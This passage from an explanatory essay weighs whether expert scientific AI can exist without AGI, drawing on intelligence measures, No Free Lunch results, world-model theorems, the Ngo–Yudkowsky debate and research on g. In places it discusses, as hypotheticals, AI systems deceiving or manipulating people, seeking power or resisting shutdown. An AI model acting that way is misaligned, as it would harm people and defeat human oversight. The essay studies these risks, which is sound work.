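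The weights are the most doubtful part of the formula, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and this number is small for reasonable languages. But ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. If a language had a one-bit command for the laboratory and a three-bit command for the first game, the chemist in the toy case would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

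Υ is also a poor guide to AGI in the usual sense, which compares machines with people. Legg and Hutter doubt that humans would score very high, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Nobody can calculate a human's score to check, because Υ depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

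### No free lunch

The "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use to argue for specialised systems, concerns average performance when every possible problem counts equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved it for search problems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. In their proof, a problem assigns one of a finite set of values to each of a finite set of places. A search method chooses where to look next based on what it has found so far, and it never looks in the same place twice. Across all possible problems, every method has the same average chance of finding any given sequence of values, so all methods, including choosing at random, perform equally well on average.

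Suppose each of three boxes is either empty or contains a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher who may open two boxes will find at least one coin in six of the eight. The order makes no difference, even if the searcher uses the contents of the first box to choose the second. For every arrangement with a coin in a closed box, another differs only in that the box is empty, so the searcher learns nothing about a closed box by opening the others.

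Now suppose there is exactly one coin and it is never in the third box. Opening the first two boxes always finds it, while opening the last two finds it only half the time. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie when all the problems in a set are equally likely. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values among the places always produces another problem in the set. The set of problems with one coin in any of the three boxes meets this condition, but it no longer does once the third box is ruled out. They report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

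Generality is therefore always relative to a set of problems. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse on the rest. But the theorem holds whichever problems those are, so it does not rule out a system that is good at both chemistry and contract law.

The fact that the real world has structure is still not enough reason to dismiss the theorem. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he and Macready weighted all problems equally as a mathematical tool, not to claim that all problems are equally likely. He adds that knowing some problems are more likely than others does not tell anyone which method to use, because performance depends on how well a method matches the problems it meets. The claim that one system can cover all human tasks therefore needs evidence that one set of assumptions suits them all.

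Wolpert's main example is science. Cross-validation chooses between prediction methods by testing them on data they have not seen, and Wolpert regards it as a formal version of the scientific method. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method that does worst on the unseen data. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well, yet no scientist would use the second. Scientists must therefore be relying on an assumption about the world, which Wolpert says nobody has stated formally. The assumption seems to work in chemistry, medicine and astronomy alike. This is a small reason to expect that some of what a system needs for research in one field would carry over to others, though the system would still have to know the new field.

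### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that a system can learn from data only if it starts with some assumptions. People are born with assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, which help them learn many things quickly but also leave gaps. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore thinks researchers should measure general intelligence against the range of human tasks, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale.

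His main distinction is between a system's skill and how efficiently it acquires skill. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or training it on enormous amounts of data. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

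Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. People tend to think otherwise because a person who plays chess well must have learned it using general abilities, but a machine may play well without them.

In simplified form, each task contributes the following amount to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

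Priors are the share of the solution the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet averages the result over all the tasks in a chosen range, giving more weight to tasks people value more.

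Two hypothetical systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.4 for each. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1, so its result is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. The second has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5, so its result is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. They do the task equally well, but the first counts as four times as intelligent.

Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation:

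- **Local generalisation** means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system has not seen.
- **Broad generalisation** means coping with unforeseen situations across a whole area of activity. A domestic robot would need it to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee.
- **Extreme generalisation** means handling entirely new kinds of task that have only abstract similarities to anything the system has met. In 2019, Chollet thought that only humans and possibly some other animals had it.

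Different kinds of expert intellectual work can require different levels of generalisation. A system with only local generalisation could classify tumours better than any specialist. Original research seems to need more, because by definition neither the system nor its developers have seen the answer. But a system that coped with every surprise in organic chemistry would need only broad generalisation, which is still less than AGI requires. Conversely, a very efficient learner that had not yet studied anything would count as highly intelligent by Chollet's formula but could not do any expert work.

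Chollet also argues that general abilities make it possible to learn chess, but that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program and little else. If the same holds for science, building a narrow HLCAI would not bring anyone much closer to AGI. But his evidence comes mostly from games, whose fixed rules make shortcuts easier to find.

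His 2019 judgement that deep learning systems were capable only of local generalisation also looks dated, because recent models score highly on the ARC puzzles he designed to test for more than that. One possible reply is that the puzzles measure something narrower than he intended. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the worry that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles and not general intelligence.

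### The world-model theorem

These definitions don't describe what goes on inside a general system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world, because an agent can keep looking at the world instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one kind of general agent must have such a model.

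Their theorem concerns an agent that moves between states of an environment by taking actions. It rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action in a given state leads to a given result never changes.
- The agent sees the current state completely and does not choose its actions at random.

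The agent receives goals made of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

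The conclusion is that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, which here means a table giving the probability of each result of each action in each state.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the rat-like robot from the first section lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left and then push the door on ten separate visits, succeeding if the door opens at most r times. Or it can turn right and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than r times. The observer repeats the offer with different values of r and watches only which way the robot turns.

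When r is 2, the door will almost certainly open more than twice, so a competent robot turns right. When r is 6, turning right still has a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, turning left is better, with a 62% chance. The observer can infer from the switch at 7 out of 10 that the door opens about 70% of the time. The robot could switch at the right point only if the rule it follows contained that information. The observer can make the same kind of inference for every other action and result.

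A less than perfect robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that for a true probability P the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, however, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned anything about such events. This matters for science because an unusual result can overturn a theory.

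The formula divides by zero when n is 1, so it doesn't cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent needs no world model to be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action. It only needs to know which action is best. If pushing the door works 70% of the time and pulling works 40% of the time, it pushes. It would also push if the figures were 90% and 10%, so an observer can't work out the probabilities from its behaviour.

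Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The reconstructed tables were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals, improving at about the rate given by the theorem. The environment was tiny, so this is only weak evidence about large systems such as language models.

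Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, showing that the result also holds for agents that sometimes act at random and for agents that cannot see the whole state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. He points out that these agents may need to understand very little. The goals in his proof have no time limit, so an agent that cannot see where it is can wander at random until it reaches the right place. It reasons only at the first move, when it works out which of the two bets is more likely to succeed, and it may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

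This kind of general agent therefore contains a world model. The agent can acquire the model while learning to reach goals, whether or not its developers intended it to, so the model does not have to exist first as a separate system.

In the theorem, a general agent is one that can reach many goals in one environment, so the result doesn't show that such an agent must be able to do expert science. A warehouse robot could satisfy the definition without being able to do anything outside the warehouse. A specialised robot chemist would also need a world model if its goals were long enough, so having a world model does not separate HLCAI from AGI or show which comes first.

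The required model is also much less than a scientific theory. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a world model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The theorem's model is a table of probabilities for states that someone has already defined, while scientists often have to work out which quantities matter. The table may not distinguish causes from effects either. Richens and colleagues show that if two things change at the same moment, an agent can reach all its goals without knowing which causes the other. For example, it could predict falling barometers and storms without knowing that breaking the barometer won't stop the rain. They cite earlier work by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent does need causal knowledge if it must adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment.

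Science is one way people get accurate models of the world, but not the only one. A driver can predict how a car will brake on a wet road without knowing any physics, and an AI system can learn a great deal from data that others have collected. The case that an AGI would have to be a scientist is stronger for areas that nobody understands yet. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent cannot learn in advance how an environment works, nothing guarantees its success at long tasks there, and it will have to learn as it goes. An AGI would need to do something close to research to treat a new disease over many months, but not to run a household.

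## Arguments about which must come first

People who think that expert science must come before general intelligence, or the reverse, rely mostly on informal arguments about what scientific work requires. Many of them work on AI safety and care about the question because a machine that could do expert science without being an AGI could give the world new medicines and materials without the risks of building an AGI.

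### A cognitive layer before AGI

Spivack and colleagues think that high-level cognitive AI must come first, in the form of planning and reasoning software on top of a language model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI has to do complex knowledge work, which takes many steps of reasoning.
2. A language model cannot do this work, however large it gets, because it only predicts probable text.
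3. A language model with a cognitive layer above it can do the work.
4. Cognitive AI is therefore a necessary precursor of AGI, and probabilistic methods alone will never produce one.

The conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true, because a laboratory could build the cognitive layer together with the rest of the AGI. The success of one design also does not show that every other design would fail.

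The claim that language models cannot do complex work was also weaker than it sounded. Spivack and colleagues support it partly with studies of people who used 2023 chatbots. In an experiment by Harvard University and the Boston Consulting Group, consultants with a chatbot worked faster, but their error rate rose by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. Law students who used GPT-4 also finished much sooner, but their legal analysis was only slightly better. These results describe the models available at the time and cannot show what later models will be unable to do.

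Later models have done a good deal of complex knowledge work. GPT-5 reasoned far better than GPT-4 on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the later Navier–Stokes proof seems clearly to be work of this kind. These results count against what Spivack and colleagues wrote in March 2024, that language models were already good enough for the cognitive layer to use and that further improvement would bring only limited benefits.

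Developers now surround their models with search tools, notes and other models, which a defender could call a cognitive layer under another name. The products of 2026 do look more like the design in the paper than the chatbots of 2023 did. But the models themselves also got much better at reasoning, which the paper did not expect. And if any software around a model and any reasoning inside it both count as the layer, no result could refute the claim. The paper also advises investors to fund the cognitive layer instead of language models. Its authors worked for a company in that business, which is a reason to treat their confidence with some caution.

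### Tasks that seem to need everything

Other writers put general intelligence first. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with NP-complete problems in computing. Computer scientists have proved that NP-complete problems can be efficiently converted into one another, so a fast solution to any one would give a fast solution to all the others. Yampolskiy has proposed a similar definition for AI, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be efficiently converted into it. Nobody has worked out such conversions for tasks like translation or vision, which lack precise mathematical definitions, so calling a task AI-complete is in practice a guess about its difficulty.

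The hunch rests on the idea that some tasks can require any piece of knowledge at any moment, and only an AGI has all of it. Translation was a standard example. To translate "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow" into French, where "piano" is masculine and "door" is feminine, the translator has to know that "it" means the door, since a narrow piano would fit through more easily. The next sentence might depend on a fact about divorce law. If translation requires everything a person knows, research surely does too.

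The list of AI-complete tasks has proved unreliable. Before 2013 it included computer vision, and some researchers added machine translation, which language models now do well. Chess is an older example of the same mistake. *Practically a Book Review*, an essay on a debate about AI risk, cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 guess that a program able to beat the best chess players would also be intelligent enough to give up chess for philosophy. Chess engines now beat the best players without having that broader intelligence.

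Chess needed much less than people thought, because searching through enormous numbers of moves was enough. Good translation perhaps did need something broad, since the language models that translate well can also summarise a contract and write a program, but it did not need a system that matches people at everything. A model can work out the sentence about the piano from the way people write about doors and furniture, without having moved any furniture itself.

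One defence of the list is that machines have solved only restricted versions of its tasks. When Ngo suggested in 2021 that AIs might pass many versions of the Turing test while still a long way from AGI, Yudkowsky made this defence, replying that they would pass only restricted ones. The defence may be right in a given case, but people can make it after every success. It would be more convincing if someone had described the unrestricted task beforehand.

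The poor record is a reason to distrust confident statements that science needs AGI, but not a very strong one, because machines first mastered the tasks with clear measures of success. Another entry on the old list was dealing with unexpected circumstances while solving a real problem, which researchers often have to do.

### General intelligence as a threshold

Some AI safety writers who think that a brilliant engineer must also be a brilliant plotter have a more specific reason than the AI-complete label. They believe that general intelligence is all or nothing, like Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A simple pocket calculator lacks that ability, and a better square-root button brings it no closer. The argument goes like this:

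1. People can form a concept of anything that follows rules, from a subatomic particle to a stock market, and then use the new concept to make plans.
2. A system either has this ability or does not.
3. Original research requires it, because a new field contains things that behave unlike anything the researcher has met before.
4. The same ability works on every subject, including how to deceive people.
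5. Any machine that can do original research is therefore an AGI, and a machine that is not an AGI will contribute nothing really new.

Critics point out that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve. Some extremely simple sets of rules have it, and ordinary computers have had it for decades without becoming intelligent. Proponents answer that a general intelligence also needs a planner that can use any concept the system comes up with. But AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for universal intelligence, has both Turing-completeness and such a planner, and programs that approximate it have not been dramatically better than others.

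Even if there is a threshold, systems could approach it gradually. Suppose that each idea a system has leads, on average, to r further ideas. Starting from one idea, the total is 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r) when r is below 1. The system has two ideas in all when r is 0.5, five when it is 0.8 and ten when it is 0.9. The total becomes infinite when r reaches 1, which is a discontinuity, but a system at 0.9 has still had ten ideas, and some of them might be good science. The argument works only if systems below the threshold are useless for research, and the existence of a threshold doesn't show that they are.

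When proponents set out this view in 2023, they could say that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs. The recent proofs leave them with three awkward options. They can call the models that found the proofs AGIs, although those models may still fail at things most people find easy. They can accept that a system can do original mathematics without being an AGI. Or they can say that proving someone else's conjecture is not original enough, and that the real test is inventing a new field. Hardly any human would pass that test, and the proponents have conceded that a weak AGI would not pass it.

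Rob Bensinger, who also writes about the risks of AI, combines the two categories in the term "STEM-level AGI", which roughly means a system that can reason about all the hard sciences as well as people can. Bensinger's case for regarding this as general intelligence starts from evolution. Humans did not evolve to do astrophysics, so their skill at it must be a by-product of some broader ability. This inference is reasonable for humans but may not hold for machines, which developers can train directly on astrophysics. A STEM-level AGI might also fail Legg's test for minimal AGI because of a weakness at one ordinary task.

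### What evolution did not select for

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, started from the same fact and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky held a long written debate about whether people could keep advanced AI under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the subject, is much more pessimistic about this than Ngo. Ngo's argument about science had these steps:

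1. Evolution shaped human brains to survive and to compete with other humans, and hardly at all to do science.
2. Some humans are very good at science anyway.
3. Developers can train an AI for science directly.
4. An AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at things humans evolved to do, such as gaining power.

In a later write-up, Ngo added a thought experiment. Chimpanzees can find their way around unfamiliar landscapes because evolution has adapted them so well to moving through the physical world. Ngo imagines a species with no more general intelligence than a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning and technology as chimpanzees are to forests. Ngo thinks this species would be better than humans at research, even in new fields, but admits that the case is weird and may not add much. Abstract reasoning is a large part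 of what people mean by general intelligence, so it is hard to see what it would mean for a species that excels at it to have only a chimpanzee's general intelligence.

Ngo also predicted that an AI trained only to answer questions would find acting in the world about as hard as chimpanzees find doing science. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted this, thinking that predicting the world and influencing it seemed much more alike than living among chimpanzees and doing science.

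Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's conclusion "in a certain broad sense" but replied that people overestimate how far they can push the science without getting the rest, because they don't know what the two have in common. He said that, similarly, nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because what it learns from red cars also works on blue ones. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and assumed that anything able to see could also hear. The exchange doesn't establish which of these two biases is larger.

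They were closer on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it possible that a machine could prove a very hard theorem by combining a huge store of shallow patterns with a deep search, without ever understanding mathematics as people do. In a comment on Ngo's write-up, he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before world-ending AI arrives. AI helped prove it in November 2026, but both sides had allowed for this, so the proof is not evidence for either side. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that such a machine could also design working nanotechnology.

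Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed several reasons why science is harder than mathematics to separate from general intelligence. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to come up with hypotheses about the real world, so a machine that does science must have some model of that world. Designing an experiment is also a kind of planning. Suppose a biologist suspects that a drug works by blocking a certain enzyme. If the biologist is right, the drug should do nothing in mice that lack the enzyme. To design this test, the biologist has to imagine mice that may not exist yet, work out what would happen to them under each hypothesis, and find a way to breed them.

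Ngo replied that contact with the world is a matter of degree, since a file of results from a particle collider is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body moving around. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI which only studied data collected by others might be less dangerous than an active scientist, but disagreed that a small ability to affect the world is much easier to build than a large one. He argued that anyone in the sixteenth century who wanted to make a single mRNA vaccine would have needed nearly everything required to make a million.

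Memory was a more promising basis for a distinction. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might interpret the results superbly but forget what it was doing if left to work for a month, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He cited the language model Transformer-XL, which, as he remembered it, was trained to attend to about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and could then handle about 4,000. Later evidence partly favours Ngo, since GPT-5 reasoned well but could not store new memories.

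Ngo forecast in 2021 that AI would surpass people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research while remaining far less general than people had expected such a system to be. This had already happened with chess, Go and protein folding. The forecast looks right for mathematics, at least to those who agree with Legg that AGI has not arrived. But AI did not become good at mathematics in the way Ngo's argument described. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a general-purpose model that does very well at mathematics. Such models learn from an enormous range of human writing, and people have written at least as much about persuasion, money and office politics as about physics. The fact that human evolution did not select for science is therefore weak evidence about which abilities such a model will acquire first.

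A more cautious version of the position concedes that an AI capable of groundbreaking science would not be narrow by present standards, but holds that it might still be comparatively weak at other things, such as gaining power. Human abilities are also uneven. Humans took over most of the planet long before anyone stated the Riemann hypothesis, although human intelligence is general enough for both. One objection is that this order may only reflect what people wanted. A fairer test would compare a history in which humanity's main aim was to prove the hypothesis with one in which its main aim was conquest.

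The cautious version fits the evidence better than the original because it allows for broad models that do excellent mathematics but have odd gaps elsewhere. It is also a weaker claim. If a system is strong enough overall, it may be better at its weakest subject than a human is at their best.

### Many specialists instead of one general system

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent. *Practically a Book Review* explains the idea in terms of tool AI, which is much the same as narrow AI. Someone who wants to cure cancer, for example, should build a tool for that purpose that makes no plans of its own. Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" (2019) extends this to an economy of separate services, some of which would develop further services. Together they could do whatever an AGI could do. AI would then do expert-level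 science without AGI, and there might never be a good reason to build an AGI.

People who want to stop the development of AGI make a related argument, that specialised AI could continue technological progress without it. Nearly all technology so far has served particular purposes, as cars and aeroplanes do, and it has still transformed life since the seventeenth century. Specialised AI could add new medicines, cleaner energy and automated factories. AlphaFold works without any model of itself, so nothing would lead it to seek power or resist being switched off. Supporters of this view admit that a collection of specialised systems would probably be more expensive to develop than a single AGI, and that a self-improving AGI would outperform it, but they think the safety outweighs these disadvantages.

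This is a better argument about what people should build than about what is possible. Protein folding suited a specialised system because the question was always the same and biologists had already determined many structures by experiment. Curing cancer has no such set of known answers to learn from. Angelou, Tilli and colleagues (2023) looked at AlphaFold and at AtomNet, a program that predicts which small molecules will act on a given target in the body. Both can go beyond their training data. AlphaFold is often accurate for proteins unlike any it was trained on, and AtomNet has found active molecules for targets that had no known ones, but neither program proposes new explanations.

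People or a program must also decide which service works on what, and notice when two results contradict each other. If people do this, the arrangement avoids AGI, but they still do most of the work of forming and testing hypotheses, so it is doubtful whether any of the machines is an HLCAI. If a program does it, the program must understand a little of everything, and the whole system might count as an AGI of the kind that Bratton and colleagues describe. Supporters of specialised AI concede that systems that interact closely enough could become something like an AGI.

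One sympathiser compares specialised AI to the body's specialised cells, such as neurons and red blood cells, which do almost all of its work. The sympathiser compares AGI to a stem cell, which can turn into many other kinds of cell but is more likely to cause cancer. The analogy illustrates the risks rather well, but it suggests the opposite order of development from the one the sympathiser wants, because every specialised cell in the body descends from an unspecialised one.

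### Designs for a scientist that is not an AGI

Some researchers have designed systems that would be useful only if scientific ability can be separated from the rest of general intelligence. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described one called STEM AI, whose developers would train a model on mathematics, science and engineering and keep it from learning about people. It would be difficult for a model with no concept of a human being to manipulate one. If the design worked, the result would be an HLCAI but clearly not an AGI, since it could not hold a conversation.

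The system would be unable to do much of science, though, because scientists record most of what they know in prose written for other scientists, and medicine and economics are about people. It could not judge which problems were worth solving, and it might not be able to explain its answers to the people who asked. If Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars is right, it would also be less safe than it seems, because it could use the skills it learned from engineering on people as soon as it found out about them. The developers of today's leading models have taken the opposite approach and trained them on much of the internet.

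The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 restricts a system's actions but not its knowledge. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching probabilities to its answers. The system's knowledge could cover people as thoroughly as proteins, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. The design leaves out the curiosity and persistence that are part of science, so people or some other system would have to choose the aims, run the experiments and decide what to do after a failure.

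Whether a Scientist AI would be an AGI depends on the definition. It could score highly under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it would not qualify under the one in OpenAI's charter because it lacks autonomy.

Yudkowsky had already objected to a similar idea. *Practically a Book Review* recounts that Ngo suggested a planner that would solve only hypothetical problems and have no interest in the real world. Yudkowsky answered that someone could describe the real world to the planner as if it were hypothetical, and the plans would then be as dangerous as any agent's. The essay adds the example of a language model that completes any text perfectly. The model would write a paper solving a great scientific problem if asked for one. It would also write an accurate story about what a malevolent AI would do next, so it must be able to work out such an AI's plans.

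If Scientist AI can identify which experiment would best separate two theories, it can probably also identify which action would best achieve a goal. Removing its ability to act may well make it safer, but it could still plan, so the design is not evidence that science requires less intelligence than action.

### Whether science is special

All these arguments depend on the assumption that scientific work makes some unusual demand on a system. Eleni Angelou held that view in November 2022, when she expected that an AI able to write down hypotheses, choose among them, design experiments and evaluate the results would have to be at least as intelligent as a human. She also expected it to pursue goals, have a fairly long memory and be aware of its own situation. To test this, she started a project at AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on questions about AI risk.

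In March and April 2023, Angelou and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could design experiments, such as one to find out whether public awareness campaigns about antibiotic resistance work. Its first designs were very impractical. When the team told it to propose several alternatives, criticise them and choose between them, the designs improved until no clear flaws remained. On the main causes of antibiotic resistance, GPT-4's answer more or less reflected the fact that nobody knows which matters most, although simplified accounts often blame farming. It then generated sensible research proposals, including one experiment that would have been extremely expensive and politically difficult.

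The team worried that the people writing the prompts might be supplying the missing ability by spotting a weakness in one answer and using the next prompt to correct it. So they wrote a series of prompts in advance and ran them without reading the answers in between. GPT-4 picked a hypothesis about how placebos work and proposed an experiment to test it.

These tests were informal and covered only a handful of topics. The team judged the answers itself, and nobody carried out the experiments. The results still cast doubt on Angelou's original view, because GPT-4 had no lasting memory of its conversations and, by the later scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, was very poor at on-the-spot reasoning. It seems that a system can design a respectable experiment on paper without most of the properties she expected it to have. But Angelou and colleagues found no model that could do the research on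 its own. They found no general part of empirical research where language models predictably failed, but they saw weaknesses in mathematics and feared these would hold the models back elsewhere. Three years later, AI's most famous successes were in mathematics.

Angelou changed her mind mainly because she couldn't explain why carrying out an experiment would make a system pursue goals but following a recipe wouldn't. A cook also has to keep track of what has happened so far and recover when something burns. She concluded that science is probably not a special kind of computation. She thinks abilities lie on a spectrum, and that what a system needs for science overlaps heavily with what it needs for other difficult tasks. She also gave up on the hope behind STEM AI, because language models had already been trained on so much text about people.

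A teammate also moved toward this view and concluded that autonomous research is more likely to emerge from a powerful general model than from a narrow model built for science. The teammate still thought that science differs from cooking in one respect. A discovery can show that much of what a system learned in training was wrong or meant something else, and the system must then revise its beliefs before it can continue.

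## Whether abilities come together in people, animals and models

If science draws on much the same abilities as other difficult tasks, as Angelou concluded, anyone who is good at science should tend to be good at many other things. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now use the same statistics to look for it in models. Both have found it, but it is weaker evidence about HLCAI and AGI than it seems.

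### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most to be good at repeating long strings of numbers and imagining how a shape would look from behind. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly.

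Spearman's explanation was a single hidden quantity that affects every test, which psychologists call g, for "general". In the simplest version,

score = loading × g + remainder

Scores and g are measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading measures how strongly a test depends on g. The remainder covers everything else, such as a particular talent, practice, or luck on the day. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

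Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, mental arithmetic 0.7 and jigsaw puzzles 0.6. The three correlations are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, which average 0.49, about the same as for real tests. The loading squared is the share of a test's variation that g explains, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for jigsaws, or about half overall. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to find loadings that would produce them. In real data, g typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists get almost the same g from quite different sets of tests, with correlations above 0.95 between the resulting versions of g.

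The other half of the variation leaves room for people's abilities to be very uneven. Someone whose g is one standard deviation above average should score 0.6 standard deviations above average on the jigsaws. But the remainder on that test has a standard deviation of 0.8, so an ordinary weakness of that size would bring the score down to 0.2 below average. Many generally clever people are therefore bad at jigsaws, even though clever people are better at them on average.

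### Abilities that come apart

People with savant syndrome have much more uneven abilities than this. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* describes them as having cognitive impairments but also at least one outstanding ability, usually in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, or mechanical and spatial skills. Calendar calculators can name the day of the week for a date such as 31 July 1914. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* adds that they can list the years in which March begins on a Friday just as quickly, and that they pick up the rules from a few calendars without using an explicit method.

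Savants show that a mind can have an exceptional skill without being good at most other things. But their skills are usually closer to those of the chess engine Stockfish than to a scientist's. In calendar calculation, for example, the rules are fixed and every question has a known answer. Savants are therefore poor evidence that someone could do original research without a broad range of other abilities.

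Brain damage can also separate abilities. A stroke can cause global aphasia, in which a person loses almost all language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) draws on such patients and on brain scans of healthy adults to argue that the parts of the brain that process language do not support other kinds of thinking. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two patients, S.A. and P.R., who could not name any pictures aloud. P.R. could write the names of only 2 out of 60. The researchers tested how well the two understood events shown without words, and concluded that people don't need the language network for this kind of understanding.

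Harder reasoning may be different. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, report that patients with worse aphasia also do worse on complex reasoning tests such as Raven's Matrices, in which a person works out the missing piece of a pattern. This may be because people rely on inner speech to solve hard problems, or because large strokes damage language and reasoning together. The evidence in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* fits the second explanation somewhat better. Among 227 patients with brain damage, only those with damage to the frontal lobes did worse than healthy people on an advanced version of Raven's Matrices, and damage on the right side had a larger effect, although most people's language depends mainly on the left side.

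These cases are better evidence that abilities are separate components than that one can develop without another. An adult who loses language and can still reason has already spent decades learning through language, so such a case doesn't show that reasoning could have developed without language.

### A general factor without high intelligence

Animals have something like g too. In mice, the first factor explains 38% to 43% of the variation across five learning tasks, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024). Most birds tested show a similar pattern, although song sparrows do not. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on matching pictures, remembering what they had seen, adjusting when the rewarded choice changed, and reacting quickly. The scores formed two clusters, and a general factor appeared only when the researchers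 left out the reaction-time task.

Some of the animal evidence may have a simple explanation. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* warns that several tasks may all depend on one mechanism, such as learning to associate a signal with food. A mouse that was good at that kind of learning would do well on all the tasks.

Even if the mouse results are right, no mouse can do intellectual work. A general factor shows that abilities are correlated across a population, but not how strong they are or how many there are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that g describes a population and does not measure how general any individual is. If a hundred pocket calculators of different quality were tested on addition, multiplication and square roots under a time limit, the best ones would be best at all three. The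 general factor would be very strong, yet none of the calculators could do anything except arithmetic.

### The same analysis on AI models

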